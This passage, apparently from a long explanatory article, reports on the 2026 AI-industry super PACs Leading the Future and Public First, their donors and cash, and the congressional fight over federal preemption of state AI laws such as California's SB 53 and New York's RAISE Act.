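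Brockman also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC aligned with President Trump, in September 2025. That was nearly a quarter of what MAGA Inc. raised between July 1 and December 22, according to *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* (Schouten, 2026). MAGA Inc. isn't part of Leading the Future's network, so none of the money it received counts toward the $125 million. The gift is easy to confuse with the unpaid half of the Brockmans' pledge to Leading the Future, which is also $25 million.

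Brockman wrote on X the week the donation became public that his larger role in politics reflected support for "policies that advance American innovation" and for dialogue between government and the technology sector. He also praised the Trump administration for its "willingness to engage directly with the AI community". Trump had signed the executive order against state AI laws a few weeks earlier, about three months after the gift. His administration had favored light AI regulation well before the September gift, so the order is weak evidence that the donation changed anything.

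The Brockmans gave a total of $50 million that September. Half went to a bipartisan network that annoyed the White House, and half supported the president's political operation.

### Receipts and cash during 2026

Leading the Future raised $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, all of it from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. It sent another $5 million each to Think Big and American Mission, and $3 million to American Mission Florida, a committee for state elections, according to Axios. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) lists Leading the Future's cash on March 31 as $51.14 million.

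That was the last large donation in the disclosed record. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reported that the parent ended June with $31.5 million after sending $10 million to each of the two affiliates. Its balance fell by almost exactly the amount it had transferred, so it could not have received a major new gift unless it also spent heavily on something else. Jesse Hunt, a spokesperson, said the money would let the network "continue building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

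Disclosed donations to the three super PACs therefore stopped at $75.85 million. That is at most 61 percent of the $125 million announced in January, up from 41 percent when the year-end reports came out. It is at most 54 percent of April's figure of "more than $140 million". The rest consists of the Brockmans' unpaid $25 million (if the network had counted it), any other unpaid pledges, and money that went to Build American AI or to committees that don't file with the FEC. Public records don't show how large each part was.

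Citation Needed gives a higher combined total of $80.8 million in its latest figures, up from $75.8 million in July. The extra $5 million looks like one of the parent's transfers counted twice, not money from a new donor. The latest figures add $5.5 million for Think Big, whose only disclosed outside donor was Conway, with $500,000.

Published cash figures for 2026 differ for the same reason as the January ones: some cover the parent alone and others cover the network.

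| Date | Cash | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2025 | $70 million | Whole network, by its own account |
| December 31, 2025 | $49.6 million | Three super PACs |
| December 31, 2025 | $39.3 million | Leading the Future alone |
| March 31, 2026 | $51.1 million | Leading the Future alone |
| June 30, 2026 | $31.5 million | Leading the Future alone |
| October 2026 | $34 million | Whole network, as The Intercept calculated |
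| October 2026 | Over $20 million | Network's super PACs, as Transformer reported |

The two October figures are hard to reconcile. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, takes the $34 million from Sledge's analysis of FEC data, while Hashim and Irwin wrote in mid-October that Leading the Future and its affiliates had "over $20m". Both could be true, but "over $20m" would be an unusual way to describe $34 million.

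The network's known spending fits the higher figure better. Donors had given $75.85 million. By mid-October the super PACs had spent $28.4 million on races, and the parent had sent $3 million to Florida and $500,000 to the nonprofit. That leaves about $44 million for overhead, other transfers and the remaining balance. A balance of $34 million implies about $10 million in other spending, while $20 million would imply $24 million. The lower figure may be the parent's balance alone. The parent had $31.5 million in July and then sent Think Big another $4.5 million, and a similar transfer to American Mission would have left it with a little over $20 million.

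The network's independent expenditures rose by about $9 million between mid-October and early December, to $37.6 million, according to Citation Needed. Subtracting that increase from $34 million would leave roughly $25 million before overhead, so a balance of just over $20 million after the election is plausible. Some of the late ads came from Building the Future, the network's super PAC for supporters of data centers. It had reported no receipts by September 30 but had spent $2.51 million by December 1, according to Transformer. It must have received money in October, which could have come from the parent or a new donor.

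### The donors who pulled back

Leading the Future's largest known loss was a second $25 million from Brockman that it never received. Around the end of September 2026, Brockman told OpenAI's staff that there were no plans to give the money and that the matter had become "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). The super PAC kept the first $25 million and had already spent part of it, although some headlines said that Brockman had "pulled" a donation, which could suggest a refund.

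Pressure from employees appears to have been the main reason. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages. Hashim and Irwin add that their own newsletter's reporting on OpenAI's links to the network had reportedly fueled the anger, so they were not neutral observers. Some OpenAI employees had by then given money to the rival network, Public First. Brockman's word "distraction" is compatible with this account, but it is not a concession about the policy, since someone can stop paying for a campaign because it causes trouble at work and still agree with its aims.

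Conway broke with the network less than two weeks later. Jay Carney, who works for Conway, told Politico that Conway regretted ever giving it money. Hashim and Irwin argue that the network repeated Fairshake's mistake of seeking donors from both parties and then alienating them with partisan moves.

The spending totals make that complaint understandable. According to Citation Needed, by July 2026 the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It had also spent $8 million opposing Democrats, more than it spent supporting them, and nothing opposing Republicans. But it spent that $8 million against one Democrat in a primary for a safe Democratic seat, so the money did nothing to help Republicans take the House. The totals also don't show whether Conway objected to the Bores campaign, the support for Republicans or the bad publicity.

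An article that appeared on October 31 went further, describing the network as "hemorrhaging donors". The version reposted as Cedar News' *Losing donors and under fire, AI industry super PAC retreats* (2026) quotes an anonymous Democratic fundraiser from Silicon Valley saying of the network's leaders, "They're trying to hide right now." The network never had many donors, though the phrase "hemorrhaging donors" suggests that many left. The public withdrawals came from the Brockmans and Conway, who had supplied about a third of its disclosed money, and nearly all of that third came from the Brockmans.

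The lack of donations in the third quarter could mean that giving to the network had become embarrassing, or that the network didn't need the money, since the parent alone had $31.5 million in July. Andreessen and Horowitz made no further disclosed donations to the super PACs after February, but unlike Brockman and Conway, they didn't publicly distance themselves from the network. If the Brockmans stay away, the network will depend on Andreessen and Horowitz for nearly all of its disclosed funding unless it finds new donors for the next election.

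## The campaign for one federal AI law in place of state laws, 2025–2026

Nathan Leamer signed the network's most detailed request to Congress on behalf of its nonprofit, Build American AI. The request was a joint letter, Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), sent on January 28, 2026, by 43 organizations, most of them conservative or free-market groups. They asked for a federal law that "temporarily preempts certain state laws and regulations specific to artificial intelligence".

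The signers did not name the laws they had in mind or say how long "temporarily" would be. Existing laws that didn't single out AI would have stayed in force, and federal agencies would have kept their powers. The letter proposed no new duties for AI companies. Congress would use the pause to work out a national framework. Much of the later argument was about whether Congress should block state laws before it had agreed on federal ones.

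The super PACs' leaders spoke more about the framework than the pause. Early in 2026, spokesperson Jesse Hunt said the network would back leaders who wanted "a clear, consistent national framework", according to NOTUS's *The AI Super PAC Fight That Might Shape the Midterms*. In July, Josh Vlasto asked for a "broad, national, consistent framework for regulation governing AI" in an interview for CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they're spending on elections*. He also denied that the network opposed state laws, and pointed out that it supported New York's RAISE Act in the weaker form that became law.

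The network's central demand for a single federal law stayed the same during 2026, but by July it was also defending New York's RAISE Act. This was the closest it came to naming duties it would accept, since the act requires safety frameworks and incident reports and imposes fines. Supporting the act is compatible with wanting a single standard. The trade group Tech:NYC, in its *Statement Following the Signing of the RAISE Act* (2025), welcomed the law because it largely matched California's and so reduced the patchwork of state rules.

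OpenAI's Chris Lehane, who helped start the network, calls the industry's work in state capitals "reverse federalism". If enough large states pass matching laws, companies get something close to a national standard without Congress. OpenAI asked California to toughen a law the company had once fought, according to *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (Stan, 2026). Stan considers this consistent with a super PAC that wants to override the states, because in both cases the industry is trying to influence who writes the rules.

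### The ten-year moratorium

The first attempt to block state AI laws came in May 2025, before the network existed, when House Republicans passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget package containing most of President Trump's agenda. One clause would have barred states and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that made AI easier to build or use, and it set no federal rules to replace the state ones.

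Republicans were using a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by a simple majority, but only if each provision affects federal spending or revenue. A ban on state laws alone would not qualify, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. States that wanted the funds would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors objected to the House version. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state had a law protecting musicians from AI copies of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with Cruz and then abandoned it. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium.

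Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank that opposes preemption, says the proposal failed because of how Cruz had to write it to fit the budget rules, not because nearly all senators rejected a ban on state AI laws. Once the compromise collapsed, senators who liked the idea had little reason to vote for it. Cruz promised to bring the proposal back.

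### The defense bill and the executive order

In November 2025, Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (quoted in Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). Build American AI began its $10 million ad campaign the same month. But the leaders never put an agreed text before Congress, and in early December they gave up on using the defense bill.

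Trump signed the executive order on December 11. It gave the Justice Department 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they interfered with interstate commerce, conflicted with existing federal rules or were otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department had to identify the state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws would lose access to part of the money left in a $42 billion broadband program, and other agencies would consider adding similar conditions to their grants. The order revived the broadband threat that the Senate had dropped in July.

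The order couldn't override state laws by itself, because it only instructed the executive branch, and Congress had passed no general AI law that let the president or an agency override them. The task force therefore had to persuade judges, and a recent precedent weakened its argument about interstate commerce. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to a California law on pork even though most of the cost fell on farmers in other states. The funding threat could work without a court ruling if a state backed down to protect its money. A state that refused could argue that only Congress may attach new conditions to funds it has already approved.

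In the order, the president also told two White House advisers to draft a bill that would override conflicting state laws, according to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*. This was an admission that he needed Congress to pass a law to override them.

### The White House's terms

The White House published the advisers' proposals on March 20, 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, and asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". Under the proposals, states could not regulate how companies develop AI, unduly burden the use of AI for anything that would be legal without it, or punish a developer when someone else used its model to break the law.

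States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, even where AI was involved. They would also keep control over where data centers are built and how they use AI themselves, for example in schools and policing.

Most of the new duties for AI companies concerned children. Services that minors were likely to use would need some form of age check and features to reduce the risk of sexual exploitation and self-harm. The White House did not want a new federal regulator. It suggested that national security agencies consult frontier model developers and learn what their models could do, but it did not ask Congress to make the developers publish safety plans or report incidents. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require both, and the ban on state regulation of development would probably have ended those requirements with no federal replacement.

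The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) said the moratorium fight had produced a consensus: "no federal AI preemption without a corresponding national framework". It said the White House proposals were starting to supply that framework. MacKenzie's *White House Proposes Framework to Preempt State AI Laws* reports that Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called the proposals "Mad Max for the AI industry". His criticism is compatible with the view that preemption needs a national framework.

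Even some of Trump's allies wanted more than the White House had offered. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, said a federal standard should keep or strengthen transparency requirements. Steptoe's *White House Releases National AI Policy Framework* (2026) lists Blackburn's own sweeping bill, which had narrower preemption, among the competing proposals.

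### The Obernolte–Trahan draft

On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Two more members from each party supported its release. Unlike the moratorium, the draft paired preemption with federal safety rules for the most powerful models.

Section 121 would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models (quoted in eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, 2026). The draft defines development as whatever a developer does or directs before a model's deployment. States could still regulate what happens afterward, including how companies sell or use AI, and enforce laws that apply to everyone. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the ban would therefore not affect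 many state laws, including those on companion chatbots.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a document from Trahan's office that named the laws the draft would affect. California would lose AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which covers watermarks for AI-generated content. According to the document, the frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized". The draft does not distinguish this from preemption, so the states' own versions would stop applying.

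In return, companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that build frontier models would have to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risk. The draft defines such a risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The companies would also have to hire a licensed auditor every six months to check whether they were following the law and whether their precautions were good enough. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office, would license the auditors and receive reports of serious incidents. State attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

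The table compares these rules with the three state laws they would replace, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). The Illinois bill was awaiting the governor's signature when the draft came out.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days |
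| Deadline if lives are in immediate danger | 24 hours | Not compared | Not compared | 24 hours |
| Independent audits | No | No | Yes | Yes, every six months |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations | $1 million per day of a violation |
| Regular filings on company ownership | No | Yes | Yes | No |

New York would have lost its shorter reporting deadline and ownership filings but gained audits, which its law lacks. California would have lost little on frontier safety. Illinois had the most to lose, because its bill already included audits. The fines are harder to compare. A violation lasting weeks could cost a company more under the draft, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the state laws might allow several penalties for a single day.

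According to DLA Piper, the federal transparency and audit duties would expire after three years, as would the preemption clause. If Congress then did nothing, states could legislate again, but there would be no federal rules for frontier AI.

Another weakness was the unclear boundary between development and deployment. A state law requiring chatbots to avoid encouraging self-harm, for example, seems safe from preemption because it regulates a product that people already use. But if a company can comply only by retraining the model before release, it could argue that the law regulates development. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* also questioned where the line would fall. Courts would probably have had to decide this for each law.

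### Why nothing had passed by election day

Opposition to the draft came within hours. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy, which House Democrats had set up, said in its statement *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". The advocacy group Demand Progress then gathered more than 130 organizations, including the service workers' union SEIU and Public Citizen, to oppose what it described as a federal ban on state AI regulation. That description fits the 2025 moratorium better than the draft, which left states free to regulate how people use AI. But it would have worried any Democrat who relied on those groups' support.

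Republicans could not pass preemption alone, because most bills outside the budget process need 60 votes in the Senate and they had 53 seats. The Washington Legal Foundation, which is sympathetic to preemption, concluded in June that passing it would take a bipartisan compromise. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who co-chaired the House commission, told CNBC there was "definitely bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing". Steve Scalise, the House Republican leader, also told CNBC that overriding state laws was "going to be the foundation of anything we do".

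A deal would have had to combine preemption with federal duties strong enough to win over Democrats, but the president was averse to such duties. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been skeptical of strict requirements for companies. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation in mid-September. Adding safety rules to the bill could therefore gain votes in the Senate but lose the president's signature.

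Congress also ran out of time. CNBC had noted in July that few working days remained. A few senators kept trying in September, but *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance to act before the midterms as "essentially shut". By September 29 the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bipartisan bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only AI measure with a plausible chance before November was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs.

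### The case for preemption

Supporters start with the cost of complying with many different state rules. The letter that Leamer signed argues that companies pass this cost on to customers, and that startups suffer most because they can't spread it over a large business. It also warns of "hundreds of AI-related bills" in the states. But most bills never become law. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 AI measures that states adopted in 2025. Most state AI laws also have little to do with building models. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House National AI Policy Framework Calls for Preempting State Laws*, says the majority target sexual deepfakes made without consent. A developer of language models can comply with many such laws without changing how it trains its models.

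Trahan's office named only five measures, from three states, that the June draft would wholly or partly displace. Some hiring and lending laws also bind developers by requiring testing or paperwork before a system's release, so the list is incomplete. But it suggests that when the draft's co-sponsor Erin Houchin referred to "fifty different state laws" in the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act* (2026), she was describing a possible future more than the situation in 2026.

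The frontier laws also use similar definitions of a frontier model, based on training with more than 10^26 computing operations, and all require safety frameworks and incident reports. A company that reported incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives were at risk, would meet both the California and New York deadlines. Separate forms and regulators still cost money, but far less than contradictory rules would.

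Cost estimates don't settle how much less, and the letter gives no figure. A widely quoted estimate of the cost of a patchwork is about privacy law. In 2022 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, calculated that 50 separate state privacy laws could cost businesses more than $1 trillion over ten years, including at least $200 billion for small businesses. The calculation assumed that states without privacy laws would pass them. It also covered rules that apply to almost any business with customer data, whereas the frontier laws apply to a handful of AI developers. The estimate shows that a patchwork can be expensive, but it can't be used to estimate the cost of complying with SB 53.

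The argument about small firms is weakest for the frontier laws. A startup that builds an app on another company's model does not train a frontier model, and the heaviest duties in California and New York start at $500 million in revenue. Supporters have better examples in AB 2013, which has no minimum company size, and in laws like Colorado's, which affect businesses that use AI to make decisions about jobs or loans. Yet the June draft would have left most rules on such uses in place, even though small businesses had the strongest case against them.

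Supporters have a better argument about interstate commerce. A company trains one model and offers it in every state, so a California rule about training affects users in Texas, who can't vote for California's legislators. The letter calls this a loss of democratic accountability. Obernolte and Trahan made a related argument about safety, that people's protection shouldn't depend on their zip code. In testimony to a House Judiciary subcommittee, Frazier compared the situation to the period before the Constitution, when the founders abandoned the Articles of Confederation.

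The argument that California's law could become the national standard doesn't fit easily with the one about fifty conflicting rules. If companies follow California's law everywhere, they face one main set of rules, though the country as a whole didn't choose it. The case for a federal law then depends less on cost than on who has the right to decide, and it supports a strict law as much as a weak one.

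Competition with China was the network's favorite argument. Hunt said that opposing groups would "open the door for China to dominate artificial intelligence". A state law could have that effect only if it noticeably slowed American developers. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly require companies to write and publish documents and report incidents. They do not limit a model's size or abilities, so the delay is likely to be small. The argument would be much stronger against a state law that banned certain kinds of training or required approval before each release. A company that can tolerate the current laws might still want preemption because a state could pass a law like that.

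### The case against preemption

Opponents' most effective objection was that Congress might remove state protections and put nothing in their place. This was plainly true of the 2025 moratorium and, for frontier safety, of the White House proposals. It was much less true of the June draft, which copied most of the state rules and added audits. In *The Great American AI Act Seeks Good Governance* (2026), Michelle Lopes Maldonado of the Center for Data Innovation called the draft "one of the most serious federal attempts yet" at a national framework. The center is part of the foundation behind the privacy estimate.

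Critics then shifted to the draft's limits. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI liked its attention to catastrophic risk but told Roll Call that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". Carson called preemption a "generational mistake" and said the draft would turn the existing floor into a ceiling. A state that discovered a new danger in how companies trained models would have to wait for Congress to act or for the three years to end. The draft let the Commerce Department write rules, and the head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation would recommend each year whether key definitions needed updating. Those provisions would help with small gaps but could not replace 50 legislatures that can each decide to act.

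Congress's record supports this worry. It had produced many AI bills but little enacted law, as the Future of Privacy Forum observes, while California, New York and Illinois worked out rules for frontier models. The June draft is evidence of the value of state action because it draws heavily on those states' rules. Without them, Congress would have had fewer tested provisions to choose from, and perhaps less reason to negotiate.

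An essay in Lawfare disputes the idea that states are laboratories for policy. A real experiment has a clear hypothesis, collects data and ends, but a state law without an expiration date tends to stay in force whether or not it works. This is a good reason to put review dates and reporting duties into state laws, but a weaker reason to stop states from passing any, because a federal law can also outlive its usefulness. The three-year limit in the June draft would have addressed that problem at the federal level.

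Opponents also appeal to the states' police power, their general authority to protect residents' health, safety and welfare. The White House accepted part of this argument when it proposed to leave general consumer and child protection laws alone. But states usually enforce such laws after someone has been harmed. A state can sue a company over a fraudulent product without knowing how the company trained it. To prevent a disaster, a state needs information from inside the developer before release, and both the White House proposal and the June draft would have taken away its power to require that information. Congress clearly has the constitutional power to override such state laws, since frontier models are sold across state lines. The police power is therefore a reason for Congress to consider leaving some laws to the states, but it would not block a well-drafted federal statute.

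### What the polls measured

In a 2025 Gallup poll cited by NOTUS, 80 percent of Americans preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The poll doesn't support Leamer's earlier claim of "broad public demand" for a national policy, because someone who wanted a strict federal law and someone who wanted strict state laws would have given the same answer.

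In late 2025, YouGov asked voters about using the defense bill to block state AI laws. The poll was for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that opposed the idea. Opponents outnumbered supporters by about three to one. The result helps explain why Republicans from conservative states were uneasy, but it applies to a proposal with no agreed federal protections. A poll that described the audits and incident reports in the June draft might have had a different result.

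Carson, who runs Public First, told NOTUS that his side had "85% of the public sentiment". That figure can't be read as the share of the public against preemption, because Carson doesn't oppose every form of it. He told CNBC in July that if Washington produced a comprehensive federal approach, "preemption is a natural part of our constitutional order".

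## Critics, the rival Public First network and the pledge to refuse the money

Many critics of Leading the Future cared more about its funding than about preemption. They complained that a few donors were drowning out voters, that the network wanted to scare legislators away from regulating AI, and that its donors would profit from the rules they sought. Some conservatives added that it was helping technology companies override the states. Most of these complaints also apply, in some form, to Public First, the rival network that Anthropic and its staff helped fund.

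### The case against the war chest

Campaign Legal Center, which also filed the FEC complaint about shell companies, counted over $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups before the midterms. The total includes money from Anthropic, Andreessen Horowitz and the Brockmans. The center argues that when the companies facing regulation pay for so much of the political debate about it, candidates stop hearing from everyone else. It cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building AI data centers in their area.

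Claypool (2026), in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, groups Leading the Future with Fairshake and the betting industry's Win for America. Claypool calls them "corporate supremacist" because they put their backers' interests ahead of either party or any candidate. By Claypool's count, companies had put $517 million into the 2026 federal elections by the end of March, more than in the whole 2024 cycle. Public Citizen later raised the figure to $650 million. Andreessen Horowitz gave $51.65 million, more than any crypto, technology or betting company on Claypool's list, and nearly all of it went to Leading the Future.

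The network usually answered that it backed candidates of both parties who favored a national standard. Josh Vlasto said in May 2026 that it was building "a broad coalition of policymakers" who would pass "a strong and smart national regulatory framework". This is a fair reply to the charge that the network is a front for one party, but it doesn't address Claypool's complaint that a group with no loyalty to either party is loyal only to its donors.

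Brad Carson of Public First unintentionally offered a better defense when he told NOTUS that a side with $50 million and most of the public behind it would probably beat a side with $100 million and little public support. If he is right, money is less able to override public opinion than the critics fear.

Critics accuse Leading the Future of intimidating politicians more than voters. Claypool says industries that copy crypto's methods use their money to "discipline" lawmakers. Carson told NOTUS that Public First wanted to reassure candidates that the "Death Star" would not turn up at their door if they engaged with AI policy. On this view, the attack on Alex Bores was mainly a warning to other politicians. An interviewee in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), an NPR story, said that "one fairly junior congressperson is not likely to have an enormous impact".

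Leading the Future had promised at its launch to oppose politicians who supported policies it disliked, so it evidently wanted to deter politicians from supporting them. But its website, which Claypool quotes, describes its purpose as "identifying, maintaining, and growing pro-AI candidates". By early July it had backed 28 candidates and opposed only one, Bores, according to CNBC. About a third of its spending went to opposing him.

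It isn't clear that the threat worked. Carson told CNBC in July that members of Congress were introducing more AI bills than before. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) found no sign in the New York result that future candidates would avoid AI safety, since the winner, Micah Lasher, had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act. But a successful threat would mainly stop bills from being introduced, and nobody can count those.

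In The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026), Matt Sledge suggested that the AI groups might simply want "a few friends in Congress", because a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill. If so, the network may not have needed to frighten anyone.

Bores made the argument about profit most bluntly, telling NOTUS that $100 million was a venture capital investment for the donors, whose "returns could be trillions". Vlasto and his co-leader, Zac Moffatt, presented light regulation as crucial to economic growth and the race with China, according to Axios. The donors' stake in AI is a good reason to check these claims, but it doesn't show that they are false.

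The network's support for the weakened RAISE Act doesn't settle the question of motive either, because the amendments made the law cheaper for AI companies and also brought it closer to California's. A donor who cared only about profit would have welcomed the changes, and so would one who cared only about consistent rules.

Some critics overstated their case. The boycott campaign QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* says the network's main goal is to "destroy AI regulation by any means", but the network supported the final RAISE Act. Still, the network made its position hard to test. By May 2026 it had not endorsed any specific bill in Congress, according to Transformer's *An Oregon congresswoman distanced herself from Leading the Future*, although Build American AI had supported the White House framework.

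Conservative critics objected to blocking state AI laws. Seventeen Republican governors had opposed the 2025 moratorium on such laws, and Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) noted that Senator Marsha Blackburn, another Republican opponent of barring them, was running for governor of Tennessee. The strongest version of their argument is that state legislators answer to local voters, and that companies that lose in a state legislature shouldn't be able to reverse the result by paying to elect a friendlier Congress.

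Some Democrats agreed. Val Hoyle, an Oregon congresswoman the network later endorsed, had called the attempt to add preemption to the 2025 defense bill a "Big Tech backroom deal" and "government overreach".

Jesse Hunt, the network's spokesperson, replied in Politico's *Americans uneasy with AI, crypto even as they spend big on midterms* (2026) that conflicting state laws would harm "our ability to win the global AI race against China". This warning was more convincing for laws that states might pass later than for the frontier AI laws of 2026, which were similar to one another.

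### How Public First began

Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, founded Public First in 2025 with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. They launched it a few months after Leading the Future to counter that network. The two networks have almost the same structure.

| | Leading the Future network | Public First network |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Josh Vlasto and Zac Moffatt | Brad Carson and Chris Stewart |
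| Super PAC for both parties | Leading the Future | Public First PAC |
| Super PAC for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Super PAC for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Nonprofit | Build American AI | Public First Action |
| Money raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Largest known donor | Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, $50 million | Anthropic, $40 million, not for use in elections |
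| Position on preemption | One federal law should override state AI laws | Only if Congress passes stronger safeguards |

The main difference between the two networks is that Leading the Future's largest known fund belongs to a super PAC, while Public First raises most of its money through its nonprofit, which can keep its donors secret.

In February 2026, Public First Action began asking candidates for Congress, governor and attorney general to fill in a questionnaire on transparency, child protection and AI's effects on work (Axios, *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate*, 2026). It also supports limits on AI chip exports and rules aimed at the use of AI for biological weapons and cyberattacks. In July it announced a $15 million project to win over Republicans and other conservatives (Baeza Garcia, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*, 2026).

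Public First originally pledged $50 million for the midterms. On June 30 it said it had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in the previous ten days, during which Bores lost the New York primary. Its organizers attributed the surge to a backlash against the industry's super PACs, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Carson told CNBC that the group planned to spend in 50 to 60 races by November.

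### Anthropic's gifts and the limits on them

Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models and competes with OpenAI, gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. Early reports described the gift as campaign money. Reuters wrote that the company would spend it "to back U.S. political candidates", and Bloomberg Government ran the headline *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). Anthropic (2026) had written about public education and promoting safeguards in its announcement that month, but had not ruled out election spending.

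When Anthropic gave another $20 million on July 21, it said that neither gift could fund efforts to sway an election at any level of government (Anthropic, 2026). Three weeks earlier, Claypool had written that the first gift did "not yet appear in FEC disclosures". It may never appear there, since the money went to a nonprofit.

Anthropic's staff gave separately, and their money could pay for election ads. Public First PAC raised about $3.4 million between April and June, according to Axios. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. The super PAC passed $3.3 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, whose largest cause was Bores's campaign.

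Jobs and Democracy also received nearly $10 million from Public First Action in the same quarter. That nonprofit, which doesn't publish its donors, therefore supplied about three-quarters of the money Jobs and Democracy got from the rest of the network. Carson told CNBC that the network's donors included employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X, but the public can't check who they were or how much each gave.

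Anthropic's gifts can help Public First Action spend more on campaigns, even though the gifts themselves can't be used in elections. If Anthropic pays for the group's educational work, the group can use more of its other donations for campaigns. Tax rules also forbid the group from making elections its main activity, and the extra $40 million for education makes it easier to spend large sums on elections while staying within that limit. Public First could do all of this without breaking its agreement with Anthropic.

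### The same objections applied to Public First

The complaint about secrecy is stronger against Public First than against Leading the Future's super PACs. In May 2026, The Nation named Public First Action as an example of the new dark money groups in AI politics. Nearly $10 million from undisclosed donors reached a Public First super PAC in a single quarter, while Leading the Future's three main super PACs reported receiving nearly all their outside money from named donors. Build American AI, however, has the same legal right as Public First Action to keep its donors secret.

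Public First appears to depend less on one source than Leading the Future does. Anthropic's $40 million was at most 40 percent of what Public First's network had raised by late July, based on the network's own total and the second gift. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had supplied about two-thirds of the disclosed money in Leading the Future's super PACs. The comparison is rough because a few unnamed people could have given much of the rest of Public First's money.

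Public First mostly supported candidates, and by October it had spent less than $1 million opposing any. But Carson also warned politicians against taking the other side, saying in June that the political risk was no longer "championing AI safety" but "ignoring the public demand for safeguards". He was making a milder threat than a $10 million campaign against one candidate, but he also implied that politicians could lose their seats over their position on AI.

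A separate super PAC, Guardrails Alliance, was more aggressive. Democratic organizers founded it with money from technology workers, and by mid-October it had spent $1.2 million against candidates backed by Leading the Future, according to Hashim and Irwin. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported that the group was targeting both Democrats and Republicans in competitive districts. Those candidates now had to consider that help from Leading the Future might bring attack ads from its opponents.

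Critics also accuse Anthropic of buying rules that suit it. Large developers can afford audits and reports more easily than small ones, and a company that already does much of what a law requires has less to change than its rivals. In its July announcement, Anthropic also called for tighter controls on advanced chips and action against "distillation attacks", in which a competitor trains a model on another company's outputs. Both measures could protect Anthropic's business from Chinese competition as well as serve their stated national security aims.

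Anthropic responds that good AI policy means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It wants transparency rules to apply only to companies developing the most powerful models, which would exempt small developers. In July it went further and said governments should be able to fine developers and, ultimately, slow or block models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe.

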